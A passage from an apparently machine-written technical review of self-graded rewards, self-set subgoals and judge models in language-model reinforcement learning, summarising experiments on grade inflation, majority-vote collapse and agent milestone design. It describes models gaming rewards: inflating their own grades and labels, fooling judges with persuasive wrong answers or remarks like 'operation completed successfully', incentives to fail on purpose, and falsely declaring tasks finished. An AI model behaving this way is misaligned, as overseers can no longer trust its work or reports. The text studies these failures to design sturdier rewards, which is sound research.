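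The comparison between conditions is more reliable, because any mismatch of scales affects both. Using the grade as the reward added about 0.37 to the inflation. By the same rough arithmetic, about 0.2 of that came from higher grades and about 0.15 from lower-scoring summaries. The rise in grades looks modest partly because a model that already gives itself 0.75 can add at most 0.25.

The two conditions differed in whether the grade affected the reward. In both, the same model graded its own answers with the same prompt, so the improvement didn't require a second grader. Making the reward independent of the grade helps because, under the training rule, a high grade and a low grade after the same answer then have the same advantage, so on average training doesn't push the grade up or down.

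Something else then has to provide the reward. Africa and Ting had reference answers for all three tasks, but developers often turn to self-grading because they have none. Africa and Ting also warn that cutting the link may not stop a model that understands its situation from inflating its grades, since the grades influence whether people trust or deploy it. Their experiment used two small models and didn't test this.

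### Rewarding agreement

Without reference answers, a developer can still avoid asking the model for a grade. A self-consistency reward pays an attempt for agreeing with the model's other attempts at the same question. The model answers $n$ times, and attempt $i$ earns

$$r(y_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if its final answer is the most common of the } n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model can't raise this reward by praising itself, but its own attempts still decide what counts as success.

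The usual justification is that votes are more reliable than individual answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that if each answer is independently correct with a probability above one half, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of answers grows. On a yes-or-no question, five answers that are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority 68% of the time. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding votes lowers that figure further. A model that does well on average still has questions on which its most common answer is wrong, and voting reliably confirms those mistakes.

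Training then strengthens whichever answer wins. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work this out for a version of reinforcement learning that penalises moving away from the current policy. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this round's reward gives the majority answer a new probability $p'$, where

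$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\lambda}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates go only part of the way in each round, but in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, in which the most likely answer's probability converges to 1 whether or not it's right.

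He and colleagues also checked this one problem at a time, using a related reward for confident answers. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, separately on each of 25 mathematics problems. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident in its existing main answer, right or wrong. In the other three, the main answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

### Early gains, later collapse

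Self-consistency still works surprisingly well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of mathematics problems, sampling 32 answers per problem. On two of the sets, the model's peak accuracy on separate tests matched that of a model trained on the true answers. On all three, the peak was roughly double the starting accuracy.

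The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose at about the same rate as with true answers, peaked after 400 to 600 updates at about three-quarters of the level eventually reached with true answers, and then fell sharply. As accuracy fell, the self-consistency reward suddenly rose, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This is the easiest way to earn full reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. One of the easier sets showed a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

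*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 updates, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to two science questions, one about dissolving sucrose and one about the top speed of a wheel. Its working contained the correct answers, but all of its attempts ended in 0, so they all earned the full reward.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five different rewards, one based on votes and four on the model's confidence in its own text. One confidence reward failed by making answers very short, and two others failed by making them repetitive, because repeating likely words makes a text look confident. Tuning the training settings changed when the collapse came but almost never prevented it. With the most stable combination of settings they found, it came after about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the DAPO dataset.

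How soon collapse happens depends heavily on the starting model. He and colleagues compared seven models under settings chosen to speed up collapse, and recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of rewards were accurate. This collapse step ranged from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers, so measuring the collapse step was a low-compute way to choose a model for reinforcement learning.

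Whether training collapses also depends on the number of problems. In runs of 600 updates, training on 32 or 128 problems didn't cause a collapse, but training on 512 or more did. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that on a small set, the model soon gives the same answer every time it attempts a given problem, so all attempts get the same reward and there is nothing left to reinforce. On a large set, they suggest, the model keeps meeting new problems on which its answers still vary, and it can earn reward on all of them by giving one answer to everything. An agent that grades its own milestones across thousands of different tasks is closer to the large-set case.

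Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that a reward that is often wrong can still help, as long as its errors on different problems don't push the model the same way. Each update combines many problems, and they estimate that a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore has little effect by itself, and unrelated errors largely cancel.

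A simple case shows how. Suppose a grader flips each correct verdict with probability $\varepsilon$. An attempt that deserves reward $r$ then receives, on average,

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. This leaves the correct reward on a smaller scale, so the expected update keeps its direction. With 30% of verdicts flipped, the expected update is 40% as large.

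Wilson and colleagues measured this by comparing each reward's update with the update from true answers. On their scale, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative number means the reward moves the model away from the true-answer direction. Randomly flipping up to 30% of verdicts left the score at about 1, and majority votes also scored about 1 on all five models they examined. They then flipped verdicts by a rule, marking the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right. The score fell to 0.29 with 20% of verdicts wrong and to −0.13 with 31% wrong.

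This is a plausible explanation of the collapse, which Wilson and colleagues didn't study. The early errors differ from problem to problem, but rewarding the answer 0 on every problem pushes the model in the same direction each time, so the error doesn't cancel out. True answers worked much better than votes even in their own training runs, which lasted only 20 updates. The model's majority answers on a standard mathematics test went from 75% correct to 77% with votes and to 85% with true answers.

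For self-graded milestones, the error rate alone is a poor measure of how safe a grader is. A grader that often makes random mistakes may do less damage than a more accurate one that consistently gives higher scores to long or confident reports.

### What does a separate grader add?

In Africa and Ting's experiment, each update reinforced the text of both the answer and the grade, so training could raise the grade directly. If the grade instead comes from a separate prompt and training reinforces only the answer, the policy has to get a higher grade through what it writes in the answer, even if the grader is the same model.

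That can be enough when checking is easy. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models combined given numbers to reach a target, and the same model then judged whether each solution worked. The verdicts became less accurate after about 200 updates, as the policy began to exploit the judge, but their accuracy recovered, and the share of actually correct solutions kept rising. A version of the model that already followed instructions well improved from just over 60% to over 80%. The untuned model succeeded with one wording of the judging prompt and failed with another. Checking such a solution takes a line of arithmetic, but an agent's claim to have understood a code repository is much harder to check.

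When the grader can't easily check the work, the policy can learn to write wrong answers that pass. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma-3-12B was both policy and judge on school mathematics problems, and the judge had no reference answers. In three of five runs, the share of answers that passed rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy. The judge went from passing 54% of wrong answers to passing 75% to 82% of them. The answers also became longer. None of this happened in the other two runs, so the outcome depends partly on chance.

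The persuasion can be crude. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that predicts how software environments will respond to an agent. The model learned to add remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The developers then hid the model's reasoning from the judge and had a fixed program determine part of the reward.

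A developer can freeze the grader so that it doesn't change along with the policy. Shafayat and colleagues did this for majority voting by collecting the starting model's majority answers once and using them as labels throughout. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Because the labels are fixed, a policy that answers 0 to every question earns almost nothing. But the labels also never improve. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from a frozen starting model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but delivered far less of the update that true answers would have produced.

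A frozen judge is easier to exploit than a frozen list of answers because it has to score text it has never seen. *Cooper* (2025) trained a policy against a fixed reward model, which scores answers. After about 120 updates, the policy had found outputs that the reward model scored too highly, so the average reward jumped to nearly 1 while test accuracy fell from 58% to below 52%.

Whether a policy finds such a weakness depends on what it happens to try. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a judge built to accept any answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. A policy seeded with such answers began to exploit the judge at around update 150, after about 300 of them had been approved. An unseeded policy produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never exploited the judge. A training run with no exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is sound, because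 a longer run or a more exploratory policy may find a weakness the first run missed.

**A co-trained judge.** The judge can be updated as the policy changes. In *Cooper*, this kept the average reward at a realistic level of about 0.5 and prevented the collapse. Final accuracy was 58.05%, about what the run without these updates had reached before it collapsed, so the updates mainly preserved accuracy rather than improving it.

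But a judge trained on its own verdicts or the policy's can settle on the same mistakes as the policy. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes how the two adapt to each other and often stabilise a shared blind spot instead of removing it. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests the judge on counterexamples before use, checks every repair against the cases collected so far, and then freezes the judge while the agent relies on it.

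**A different model.** A copy of the policy also tends to miss what the policy missed. Suppose that 30% of an agent's claimed repairs are wrong. A grader that overlooks one in five of these lets through wrong repairs in 6% of attempts. If the grader shares most of the agent's misunderstandings and overlooks four in five, that rises to 24%. Training then rewards those attempts as if they were correct. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey the literature and conclude that a model's skill at judging written reasoning closely tracks its own reasoning ability. If so, a copy is likely to be least reliable on the tasks that the agent finds hardest, which are also the ones where milestones matter most.

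A separate problem is self-preference, where a grader marks its own work more generously than equally good work by someone else, even when it could spot the errors. Africa and Ting's results suggest that this isn't universal, since their models didn't overrate their own arithmetic when nothing depended on the grade. There are signs of it on harder material. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that when a model wrote a mathematical proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where a separate verifier easily found flaws. The verifier had special training in finding flaws, so this isn't a clean test of self-preference, which would have the same model grade both its own proofs and other people's.

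Using a different model as the judge avoids some of this, but that model has its own blind spots and preferences, and Wang and colleagues point out that the policy can learn to cater to them. Researchers often suggest combining several judges. *AgensFlow* (2026), a system for coordinating teams of agents, averages the scores of judges from different companies to reduce bias from any one model family, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) recommends mixing critic models or adding outside checks. In the Gemma experiment, however, wrong answers still passed more often over time when they had to satisfy two judges. The share that passed started lower, at 32%, but rose to 54% and 61% in the two runs where the researchers checked this.

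Some model judges were not exploited during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small model with a judge designed to give realistic probabilities that an answer is correct. Over 25,600 answers per run, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The calibrated judge tracked the truth about twice as closely as an ordinary one. But the ordinary judge also gave too little reward on average, so calibration may not be what prevented exploitation. Both runs may also have been too short for the policy to find a weakness.

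### Anchoring the grader

Self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, predate most of these experiments. Their model scored several of its own answers to each prompt, and training favoured the answers it had scored highest. Because this uses only the ranking, a model that gives every answer full marks gains nothing, just as a constant bonus cancels in GRPO. But a consistent preference for a certain style still affects the ranking, and the method has no outside check to correct it. The study by He and colleagues, which found collapse inevitable, left out general-purpose methods of this kind, so its finding doesn't directly cover them.

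The Chinese company Moonshot AI added such a check when training Kimi K2, a model it released in 2025. A program can verify the model's answers on some training tasks, such as mathematics and competitive programming, but not on others, such as writing a research report. On the second kind, the model acts as its own critic, comparing pairs of its answers against written criteria. Moonshot keeps updating the critic with verified results from the model's latest attempts at the first kind. The critic therefore changes along with the policy, as in *Cooper*, but it learns partly from results that neither of them can influence.

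The criteria also rule out some easy forms of persuasion. An answer may not open with a compliment to the user or explain why it is a good answer. The second rule would have ruled out the remarks that the *Qwen-AgentWorld* model added. But the criteria also discourage disclaimers and hedging, and Moonshot acknowledges that they may favour answers that sound confident even when the question is uncertain. This is the more harmful kind of error by Wilson and colleagues' analysis, because it favours the same style on every prompt.

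Kimi K2 shows that a developer can use self-grading in a large, successful model. It is weaker evidence of how much the anchor contributed, because its benchmark results reflect its whole training. The approach also assumes that a critic that gets better at judging mathematics and code gets better at judging essays. That seems likely for some skills, such as noticing contradictions, and less likely for judgments of taste or relevance.

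### Paying for an accurate grade

DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, changes what the self-grade is worth. Shao and colleagues had their model write a proof, followed by an analysis of its flaws and a score $s'$ for its own work. The possible scores are 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A separate verifier gives the proof its own score $s$. It also rates the quality of the self-analysis with a number $m$ from 0 to 1. If the response has the right format, the reward is

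$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

The first part pays for a good proof. The second pays for agreeing with the verifier about how good it is, and for giving real reasons. With a perfect analysis ($m = 1$), the rewards are:

| Verifier's score | Model reports 0 | Model reports 0.5 | Model reports 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
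| 1 (complete) | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

A false claim of success earns nothing, while admitting a failure earns 0.24. This breaks Africa and Ting's first assumption, because no grade guarantees full reward. The reward also encourages the model to find and fix flaws before it finishes, since a repaired proof earns more than an admission of failure.

The formula closely resembles the Soviet bonus that Weitzman analysed. With the rates in the earlier example, a factory that announced $t$ and produced $y$ earned $y - 0.3\,|y - t|$. With $m = 1$, DeepSeek's reward is

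$$0.24 + 0.76\,\big(s - 0.32\,|s' - s|\big)$$

which has the same form and nearly the same penalty rate. The main difference is that the model announces its result after the work instead of before. As with the factory, a model that isn't sure does best by reporting its median expectation. If it thinks a proof has a 60% chance of being complete and a 40% chance of being fatally flawed, it should report 1. The report is therefore an honest best guess, but it doesn't convey how confident the model is.

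The weights also matter. If they were reversed, with 0.24 for the proof and 0.76 for the self-assessment, a model that deliberately wrote a worthless proof and said so would earn 0.76. If it made a real attempt with a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of a fatal flaw, it would do best to score itself 0, and would earn 0.24 × 0.3 + 0.76 × 0.7 = 0.60 on average, so it would do better to fail on purpose. With the weights that Shao and colleagues chose, the real attempt earns 0.40 and the deliberate failure 0.24. In general, the proof has to carry at least as much weight as the self-assessment to avoid rewarding deliberate failure over a real attempt.

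All of this depends on the verifier, because the model now has an incentive to match the verifier's assessment even when that assessment is wrong. Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored, rewarding it for scores close to theirs. They noticed that it could earn full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right low score and inventing the flaws. So they trained a meta-verifier on mathematicians' ratings of the verifier's analyses, and made the meta-verifier's rating part of the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

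The verifier is closely related to the model that writes the proofs, so the two could well share blind spots. In each round of training, Shao and colleagues trained the verifier first and then used its weights as the starting point for the proof writer. From the second round on, the new verifier started from a model that combined both skills. The two models are rewarded for different things, though, and the verifier's reward originally came from human experts.

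Mathematicians also checked the results of the finished system. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its own proofs. These results came from a search that produced and checked many proofs per problem, so they don't isolate the effect of rewarding accurate self-assessment. But they rule out the pattern in Africa and Ting's experiment, in which grades approached 1 while the work stayed poor.

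In the last two rounds of training, an automatic procedure replaced the mathematicians who had been labelling new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof many times, and further checks test whether the flaws it reports are real. Shao and colleagues found that the labels agreed well with expert judgment. However, a proof gets full marks if none of the analyses finds a valid flaw, so a proof with a mistake that the verifier consistently misses goes into its next round of training as an example of a correct one.

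## Do agents that set subgoals within a task drift in practice?

In published experiments, language-model agents that write their own subgoals or judge their own progress usually get better at their tasks during training. But researchers have mostly measured task success and have rarely checked whether the subgoals became easier or the judgments more generous. Severe drift would probably have lowered task success, but mild drift could easily have gone unnoticed.

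The conflict of interest is avoidable, at least in principle. Reinforcement learning had a design that avoids it decades before language-model agents existed.

### Managers and workers

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, one part of an agent sets subgoals and another part tries to reach them. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, by Dayan and Hinton, described a version in the early 1990s in which a manager sets a task for a sub-manager and rewards it for completing the task. The manager gets its own tasks and rewards from the manager above it, and the top level is rewarded for reaching the goal that the designer chose.

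"Feudal Reinforcement Learning" uses "reward hiding" as its main rule. A sub-manager earns its reward for doing what its manager asked, even if this doesn't help the manager. If it ignores the request but happens to achieve the manager's own goal, it earns nothing. The lower levels can therefore learn useful skills before the agent has reached the overall goal.

The design also removes the manager's reason to set easy subgoals. The agent in the earlier example repaired a program 30% of the time when it set out to name the faulty function, and 20% of the time when it set out to list the files. With a bonus of 0.2 for reaching its own milestone, it got more reward on average by listing files (0.40 against 0.38). If we split the agent into a manager that chooses the subgoal and a worker that carries it out, the worker gets the bonus and the manager gets only the outcome reward. The manager then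 compares 0.30 with 0.20 and asks for the faulty function, even though the worker would earn more from listing the files.

Dayan and Hinton tested the idea on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they divided into quarters, then each quarter again, and so on. A manager could tell the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search the current area. The system started out slower than ordinary reinforcement learning, because many low-level moves failed to carry out the orders. Later it learned to reach the goal much faster, and the same pattern appeared after they moved the goal. They had done little to tune the settings, so the size of the advantage doesn't mean much.

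Subgoals in the maze were also harder to game because the managers chose from a short, fixed list and a program could check each subgoal by looking at the agent's position. A language model can write any subgoal, and it may be hard for anyone else to tell whether the agent reached it. A drawback of the maze design is that each sub-manager must learn to carry out every task its manager might set, including useless ones.

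Rewarding the manager only for the outcome also does nothing to encourage it to set substantial subgoals. Bacon, Harb and Precup's 2017 option-critic architecture had this problem. An option is a sub-policy with its own rule for when to stop, and option-critic learns both parts from the task reward alone. The learned options often degenerate. Some stop after a single step, so the hierarchy no longer does anything, and sometimes one option takes over the whole task.

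The first failure follows from how the method values stopping. Let $Q(s,\omega)$ be the expected reward for continuing with option $\omega$ in situation $s$, and let $V(s)$ be the expected reward for choosing again. If the agent always chooses the best available option, then

$$V(s) = \max_{\omega'} Q(s,\omega') \ge Q(s,\omega)$$

so stopping to choose again never costs anything, and it helps whenever another option is even slightly better. Harb, Bacon and colleagues addressed this in 2018 with a "deliberation cost" $\eta$ for switching, so that the agent benefits from stopping only if $V(s) - Q(s,\omega) > \eta$. If continuing is worth 0.50 and the best alternative is worth 0.52, an agent without the cost switches, while an agent with a cost of 0.05 carries on. The designer still has to choose $\eta$, and too high a value can leave one option in control of everything.

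### Rewarding the agent's own verdicts

Language-model agents often combine the manager and the worker in one model, with one reward for both. In the Self-Guide system of Wang, Wu and colleagues, the policy's verdict before each action consists of a short reason and a label: positive, neutral or negative. If an attempt contains $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative labels, its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{env}} + 0.1\,\lambda\,(n_+ - n_-)$$

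where $R_{\text{env}}$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and $\lambda$ depends on the stage of training. A run lasts 100 training steps and has four phases:

- Until step 40, $\lambda$ is 0. The labels and reasons guide the next action but earn nothing.
- From step 40 to step 50, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1.
- From step 50 to step 70, $\lambda$ stays at 1.
- From step 70 to step 80, $\lambda$ falls back towards 0, so that training ends on the environment's reward.

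The last phase drops the label reward because it isn't potential-based shaping and could pull the final policy away from the real task.

While $\lambda$ is 1, the reward for labels can exceed the reward for success. An attempt in the household simulator ALFWorld can last 50 steps. If the agent fails but labels every step positive, it earns 50 × 0.1 = 5. If it succeeds in 10 steps and labels them all positive, it earns 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Even a failure with 21 positive labels and no negative ones earns more than that success. Because GRPO trains the labels and the actions together, it can make the word "positive" more likely without improving the actions.

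Increasing $\lambda$ gradually gives only limited protection against this, because GRPO cancels the size of a bonus when all attempts in a group fail or all succeed. In those groups, the labels have almost their full effect as soon as $\lambda$ rises above zero. The size of $\lambda$ matters only in groups with mixed outcomes.

Wang, Wu and colleagues still found that rewarding the labels worked better than using them only as guidance. They tested three models on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (where agents carry out simple experiments). Rewarding the labels raised the success rate in all nine combinations, by between 0.8 and 8.5 percentage points. If the policy learned to inflate its labels, the damage was smaller than the benefit of rewarding them.

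They also varied the schedule on WebShop, using the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B:

| Training | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO without labels | 32.0% |
| Labels guide actions but earn nothing | 49.2% |
| Labels earn full reward from the start | 39.7% |
| Full schedule, but without the final withdrawal | 53.2% |
| Full schedule | 56.3% |

Rewarding the labels from the start was worse than never rewarding them. Starting at step 15 or 25 also gave worse results than waiting until step 40. The benefit of withdrawing the reward at the end is less certain, since it is only about 3 points and the paper reports its main results without error margins.

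Wang, Wu and colleagues explain the poor result for early reward by saying that the first labels are unreliable, so the policy learns from bad judgments. Label inflation would explain it too, because a policy rewarded from the start has more time to learn to call everything positive. The researchers didn't measure label inflation, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations or show whether labels became inflated under the full schedule but did too little harm to cancel the gains. A simple check would be whether the share of positive labels in failed attempts rises after step 40.

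The closest test gave a fixed policy, taken from step 40, guidance from different stages of training. The policy succeeded 18% of the time with guidance from step 10, 25% with guidance from step 40, and 27% with guidance from step 80. The guidance therefore became more useful, but each label comes with a written reason, which could help the agent choose its next action even if the label were always positive. Most of the improvement in success also came before the labels earned any reward.

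WebShop tests the incentive only weakly, because its attempts last at most 15 steps and a failure can earn at most 1.5 from labels. A success whose steps all have positive labels earns less than 1.5 only if it takes fewer than five steps. The same comparison would be more informative on ALFWorld, where a failure can earn 5.

However, long failures on WebShop are worth examining closely, because guidance changed how the models failed even before training. Among failed attempts, the share in which the agent bought something without selecting any required feature fell from 69% to 22%, while the share in which it kept repeating the same search rose from 18% to 68%. An agent that keeps searching has more steps to label, and if it labels those steps positive, the reward favours repeating the search.

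Teaching the agent to write better labels before reinforcement learning didn't solve the problem. In another experiment, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained the 1.7B model to write labels that a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, approved after seeing the whole attempt. The labels improved, but reinforcement learning was unstable when they were used as a reward. The researchers attribute the instability to a mismatch between the recorded attempts used to teach labelling and the new attempts that the policy produced as it changed.

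### A bonus that shrinks with real success

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, limit the self-awarded reward by comparing it with real results. After each attempt, the agent gives itself a score $\phi$ between 0 and 1 for how much of the task it completed. Its bonus on task $x$ is

$$R_{\text{int}} = \max(0,\; \phi - \Phi_x)$$

where $\Phi_x$ is the best success rate that any earlier group of attempts at that task achieved. The environment measures those successes, so the agent can't raise or lower $\Phi_x$ by changing its scores.

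Suppose an agent fails a task but scores itself 0.6. If it has never solved the task, it earns a bonus of 0.6. If its best earlier group succeeded half the time, it earns 0.1, and if every attempt in an earlier group succeeded, it earns nothing. The most it can gain from an inflated score therefore shrinks as it masters the task. This protection is weakest on tasks it has never solved, where the outcome reward also gives GRPO nothing to learn from.

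The bonus is only partly the reward for improvement that Zhang and colleagues describe, because the formula compares a score for partial progress with a rate of complete success. If the agent's best success rate stays at 50%, it can get 60% of the way through the task every time and keep earning 0.1 without improving. Comparing each score with the agent's best earlier score would fix that, but it would also let the agent influence the baseline.

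In the simpler of two versions, the agent writes its score afterwards in response to a separate prompt, and training reinforces only its actions. It therefore can't directly learn to write higher scores, although it could learn to make failed attempts look more complete. On WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 79.7% of the time with this bonus and 74.7% without it, when rewards were added up over time in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the agent's score with the environment's success signal, it succeeded 75.0% of the time. The agent's scores seem to have contained useful information about partial progress, although there were only three runs and the results varied by about 3 points between them.

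The agent's judgment also got worse during training. Along with its score, the agent states whether the attempt succeeded, and these statements became steadily less accurate as the policy improved, even though the prompt included the real outcome. Zhang and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it isn't clear whether the agent became too generous or just less reliable.

The second version trains the self-assessment as well, with the reward

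$$R_{\text{reflect}} = R_{\text{ext}} \cdot \mathbf{1}\{c = I_{\text{ext}}\}$$

Here $c$ is the agent's verdict, now written without seeing the outcome, $I_{\text{ext}}$ is the actual outcome, and $R_{\text{ext}}$ is the outcome reward. The last factor is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The accuracy of the verdicts dipped early in training, then recovered and kept rising. The complete system, which also stores written lessons from earlier attempts, had a success rate of 82.3% on WebShop, compared with 78.9% for the version with untrained self-assessment.

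This formula gives an agent nothing for correctly admitting failure, because in the paper's own analysis a failed attempt has an outcome reward of zero. An agent that always claims success would collect as much of this reward as a perfectly honest one. Its accuracy would also rise during training, because more of its attempts would succeed. The rising accuracy is therefore weak evidence of honest self-assessment unless the figures for failed attempts are shown separately. DeepSeekMath-V2 avoided this problem by giving its model a reward of 0.24 for admitting a fatal flaw.

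The reward also trains only the agent's verdict on whether it succeeded, not the progress score that earns the bonus. An agent could learn to give very accurate verdicts and still overstate how close its failed attempts came to succeeding.

### Penalties without a completion bonus

*HIPIF* gives the policy more freedom than Self-Guide or RetroAgent, because it writes its subgoals in ordinary language and decides when it has completed them. But it earns nothing for completing them. Success at the whole task earns 10 at every step of the attempt, and failure earns 0. Simple rules then subtract 0.1 from a step for each of these errors:

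If completing a subgoal earns no reward, the agent has no incentive to choose subgoals because they are easy. In the earlier formula $q(m) + b\,p(m)$, the bonus $b$ is now zero, so apart from the small penalties, a milestone affects the expected reward only through the chance $q(m)$ of completing the task. Ten trivial subgoals earn no more than three useful ones. If the agent falsely declares a subgoal complete, it gains nothing directly and may lose track of the task. In one example, an agent without the progress-checking step had to put two rolls of toilet paper in a toilet. It moved on to placing the second roll before finding it, and failed.

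The penalties are also too small to make a failure score higher than a success. Even a step with all four penalties scores 9.6 in a successful attempt, while the best possible step in a failed attempt scores 0. In Self-Guide, by contrast, a failed attempt with enough positive labels can score higher than a successful one.

Penalties have a strong effect when every attempt in a group fails. Consider eight failed attempts of 50 steps each, with a penalty on 20 of the 400 steps. *HIPIF* compares individual steps, so the mean reward across all 400 is −0.005 and the standard deviation is about 0.022. Each penalized step gets an advantage of about −4.4, and every other step gets about +0.2. On tasks it never completes, the policy therefore learns mostly to avoid penalties.

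It could do so without setting better subgoals. Even a pointless subgoal passes the first check if it mentions one object in view. The count of repeated actions restarts with each new subgoal, so an agent could try the same useless action twice, announce a new subgoal and try it twice more. This slightly favors short subgoals when the policy is failing. Once some attempts succeed, the difference of 10 between success and failure outweighs this effect.

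A 3B model trained with the full method succeeded 96.1% of the time on ALFWorld, compared with 73.4% for ordinary GRPO. It also beat GRPO on VirtualHome, another household simulator (63.3% against 46.9%), and on ScienceWorld (64.8% against 43.1%). Removing the step in which the agent reflects on its progress lowered its ALFWorld success rate to 87.8%, and removing the penalties lowered it to 90.3%, still far above GRPO.

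The last of these results raises the question of how much an agent gains from being rewarded for its subgoals or verdicts, rather than just from writing them. *HIPIF* and Self-Guide both tested versions in which only the real task earned reward:

| System and model | Neither subgoals nor labels | Written, but without reward or penalties | Full system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Guide, Qwen3-1.7B | 72.7% | 81.3% | 89.8% |
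| Self-Guide, Qwen3-4B | 86.7% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| Self-Guide, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.6% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| *HIPIF*, Qwen2.5-3B | 73.9% | 90.3% | 96.1% |
| *HIPIF*, Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 91.4% | 99.2% |

These figures are all success rates on ALFWorld. Between a third and three quarters of each system's improvement came without any reward or penalty for the subgoals or labels. A developer worried about drift could leave out that reward or penalty and lose 3 to 9 percentage points. The outcome reward would still train the agent to write subgoals that help it succeed.

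For *HIPIF*, the comparison slightly overstates the benefit of subgoals, because the system also replaces the detailed record of each finished subgoal with a short summary. The version without subgoals lacks these summaries, so some of its poor performance probably comes from having to read a long history.

*HIPIF* doesn't report how difficult the subgoals were or whether their difficulty changed. Its step counts are some indirect evidence against padding, since an agent that filled its plans with needless actions would presumably take longer. The 3B agent needed an average of 16.5 steps to finish an ALFWorld task, compared with 20.7 without the penalties and 38.0 without subgoals. But a subgoal can be trivial without adding many steps. In one VirtualHome example, the agent walks to the sink, sees the faucet there, and then sets a subgoal of finding the faucet. Padding of this kind can appear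 even when it isn't rewarded, as it did in the plans that Hounwanou and colleagues collected. Rewarding each completed subgoal would give the agent a reason to do more of it.

Researchers could test for drift directly by saving subgoals from early and late in training, together with the situations in which the agent set them, and having the same frozen copy of the agent attempt them all. If the copy reaches the late subgoals more often, either the subgoals or the situations have become easier. If the copy does no better on the late subgoals but the trained agent does, the agent has improved. The same test would work for a checklist that a model writes for its own work.

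### Milestones from another model

The alternative is to have another model set the milestones instead of the policy. In MiRA, a training method by Wang, Gooding and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro writes and checks the milestones for web tasks. A separate model, the potential critic, learns from these checks to estimate progress from 0 to 1. For example, if an agent reaches the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, the critic is trained to estimate progress at step 3 as 0.5. The policy earns a small extra reward whenever the critic's estimate rises.

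The policy can't increase its reward by writing shorter or easier subgoals. The critic also learns only from attempts that completed the whole task, so it is less likely to reward steps that don't help complete it. But the policy might still find actions that the critic overrates.

After learning from demonstrations, Gemma 3 12B scored about 31% on a benchmark of 165 web tasks. MiRA raised this to 43.0%. Without the potential critic, training reached only about 35%, so the milestones accounted for most of the improvement. This result is hard to compare with the self-set subgoals of *HIPIF* because the models and tasks differ. None of these papers trains the same agent once with its own subgoals and once with another model's, which would show directly how much worse the agent performs when it controls its subgoals.

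When a stronger model sets the milestones, an agent that can't reach even the first one gets little help from the extra reward. The stronger model also has to understand the tasks well enough to divide them up, and a developer training the most capable model available may not have such a model.

Wang, Gooding and colleagues did not find that the agent exploited its milestones, but the way it failed changed. The share of attempts in which it got stuck fell from about 33% to 21%, while the share in which it stopped and wrongly treated the task as finished rose to about 31%. Other trained agents showed the same tendency, so the milestones probably weren't the main cause. The researchers give two reasons why agents stop too early. Training strongly rewards the actions that end a successful attempt, so the agent learns to try them even when it isn't sure. And if an attempt reached the right page,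 the model that judges the final result often accepts it without checking the details of the answer.

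## What do agents that write their own practice tasks drift towards?

Designers of self-curricula try to keep the proposer from writing trivial tasks by rewarding it for tasks that take the solver a long time, that the solver usually fails, or that produce conflicting answers. Each of these rules also rewards some other kind of bad task. In experiments, proposers have drifted towards questions that are repetitive, long-winded or paired with wrong answers. One group also found a drift towards easy questions, even though the proposer got no reward for them.

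### Rewards for taking up the solver's time
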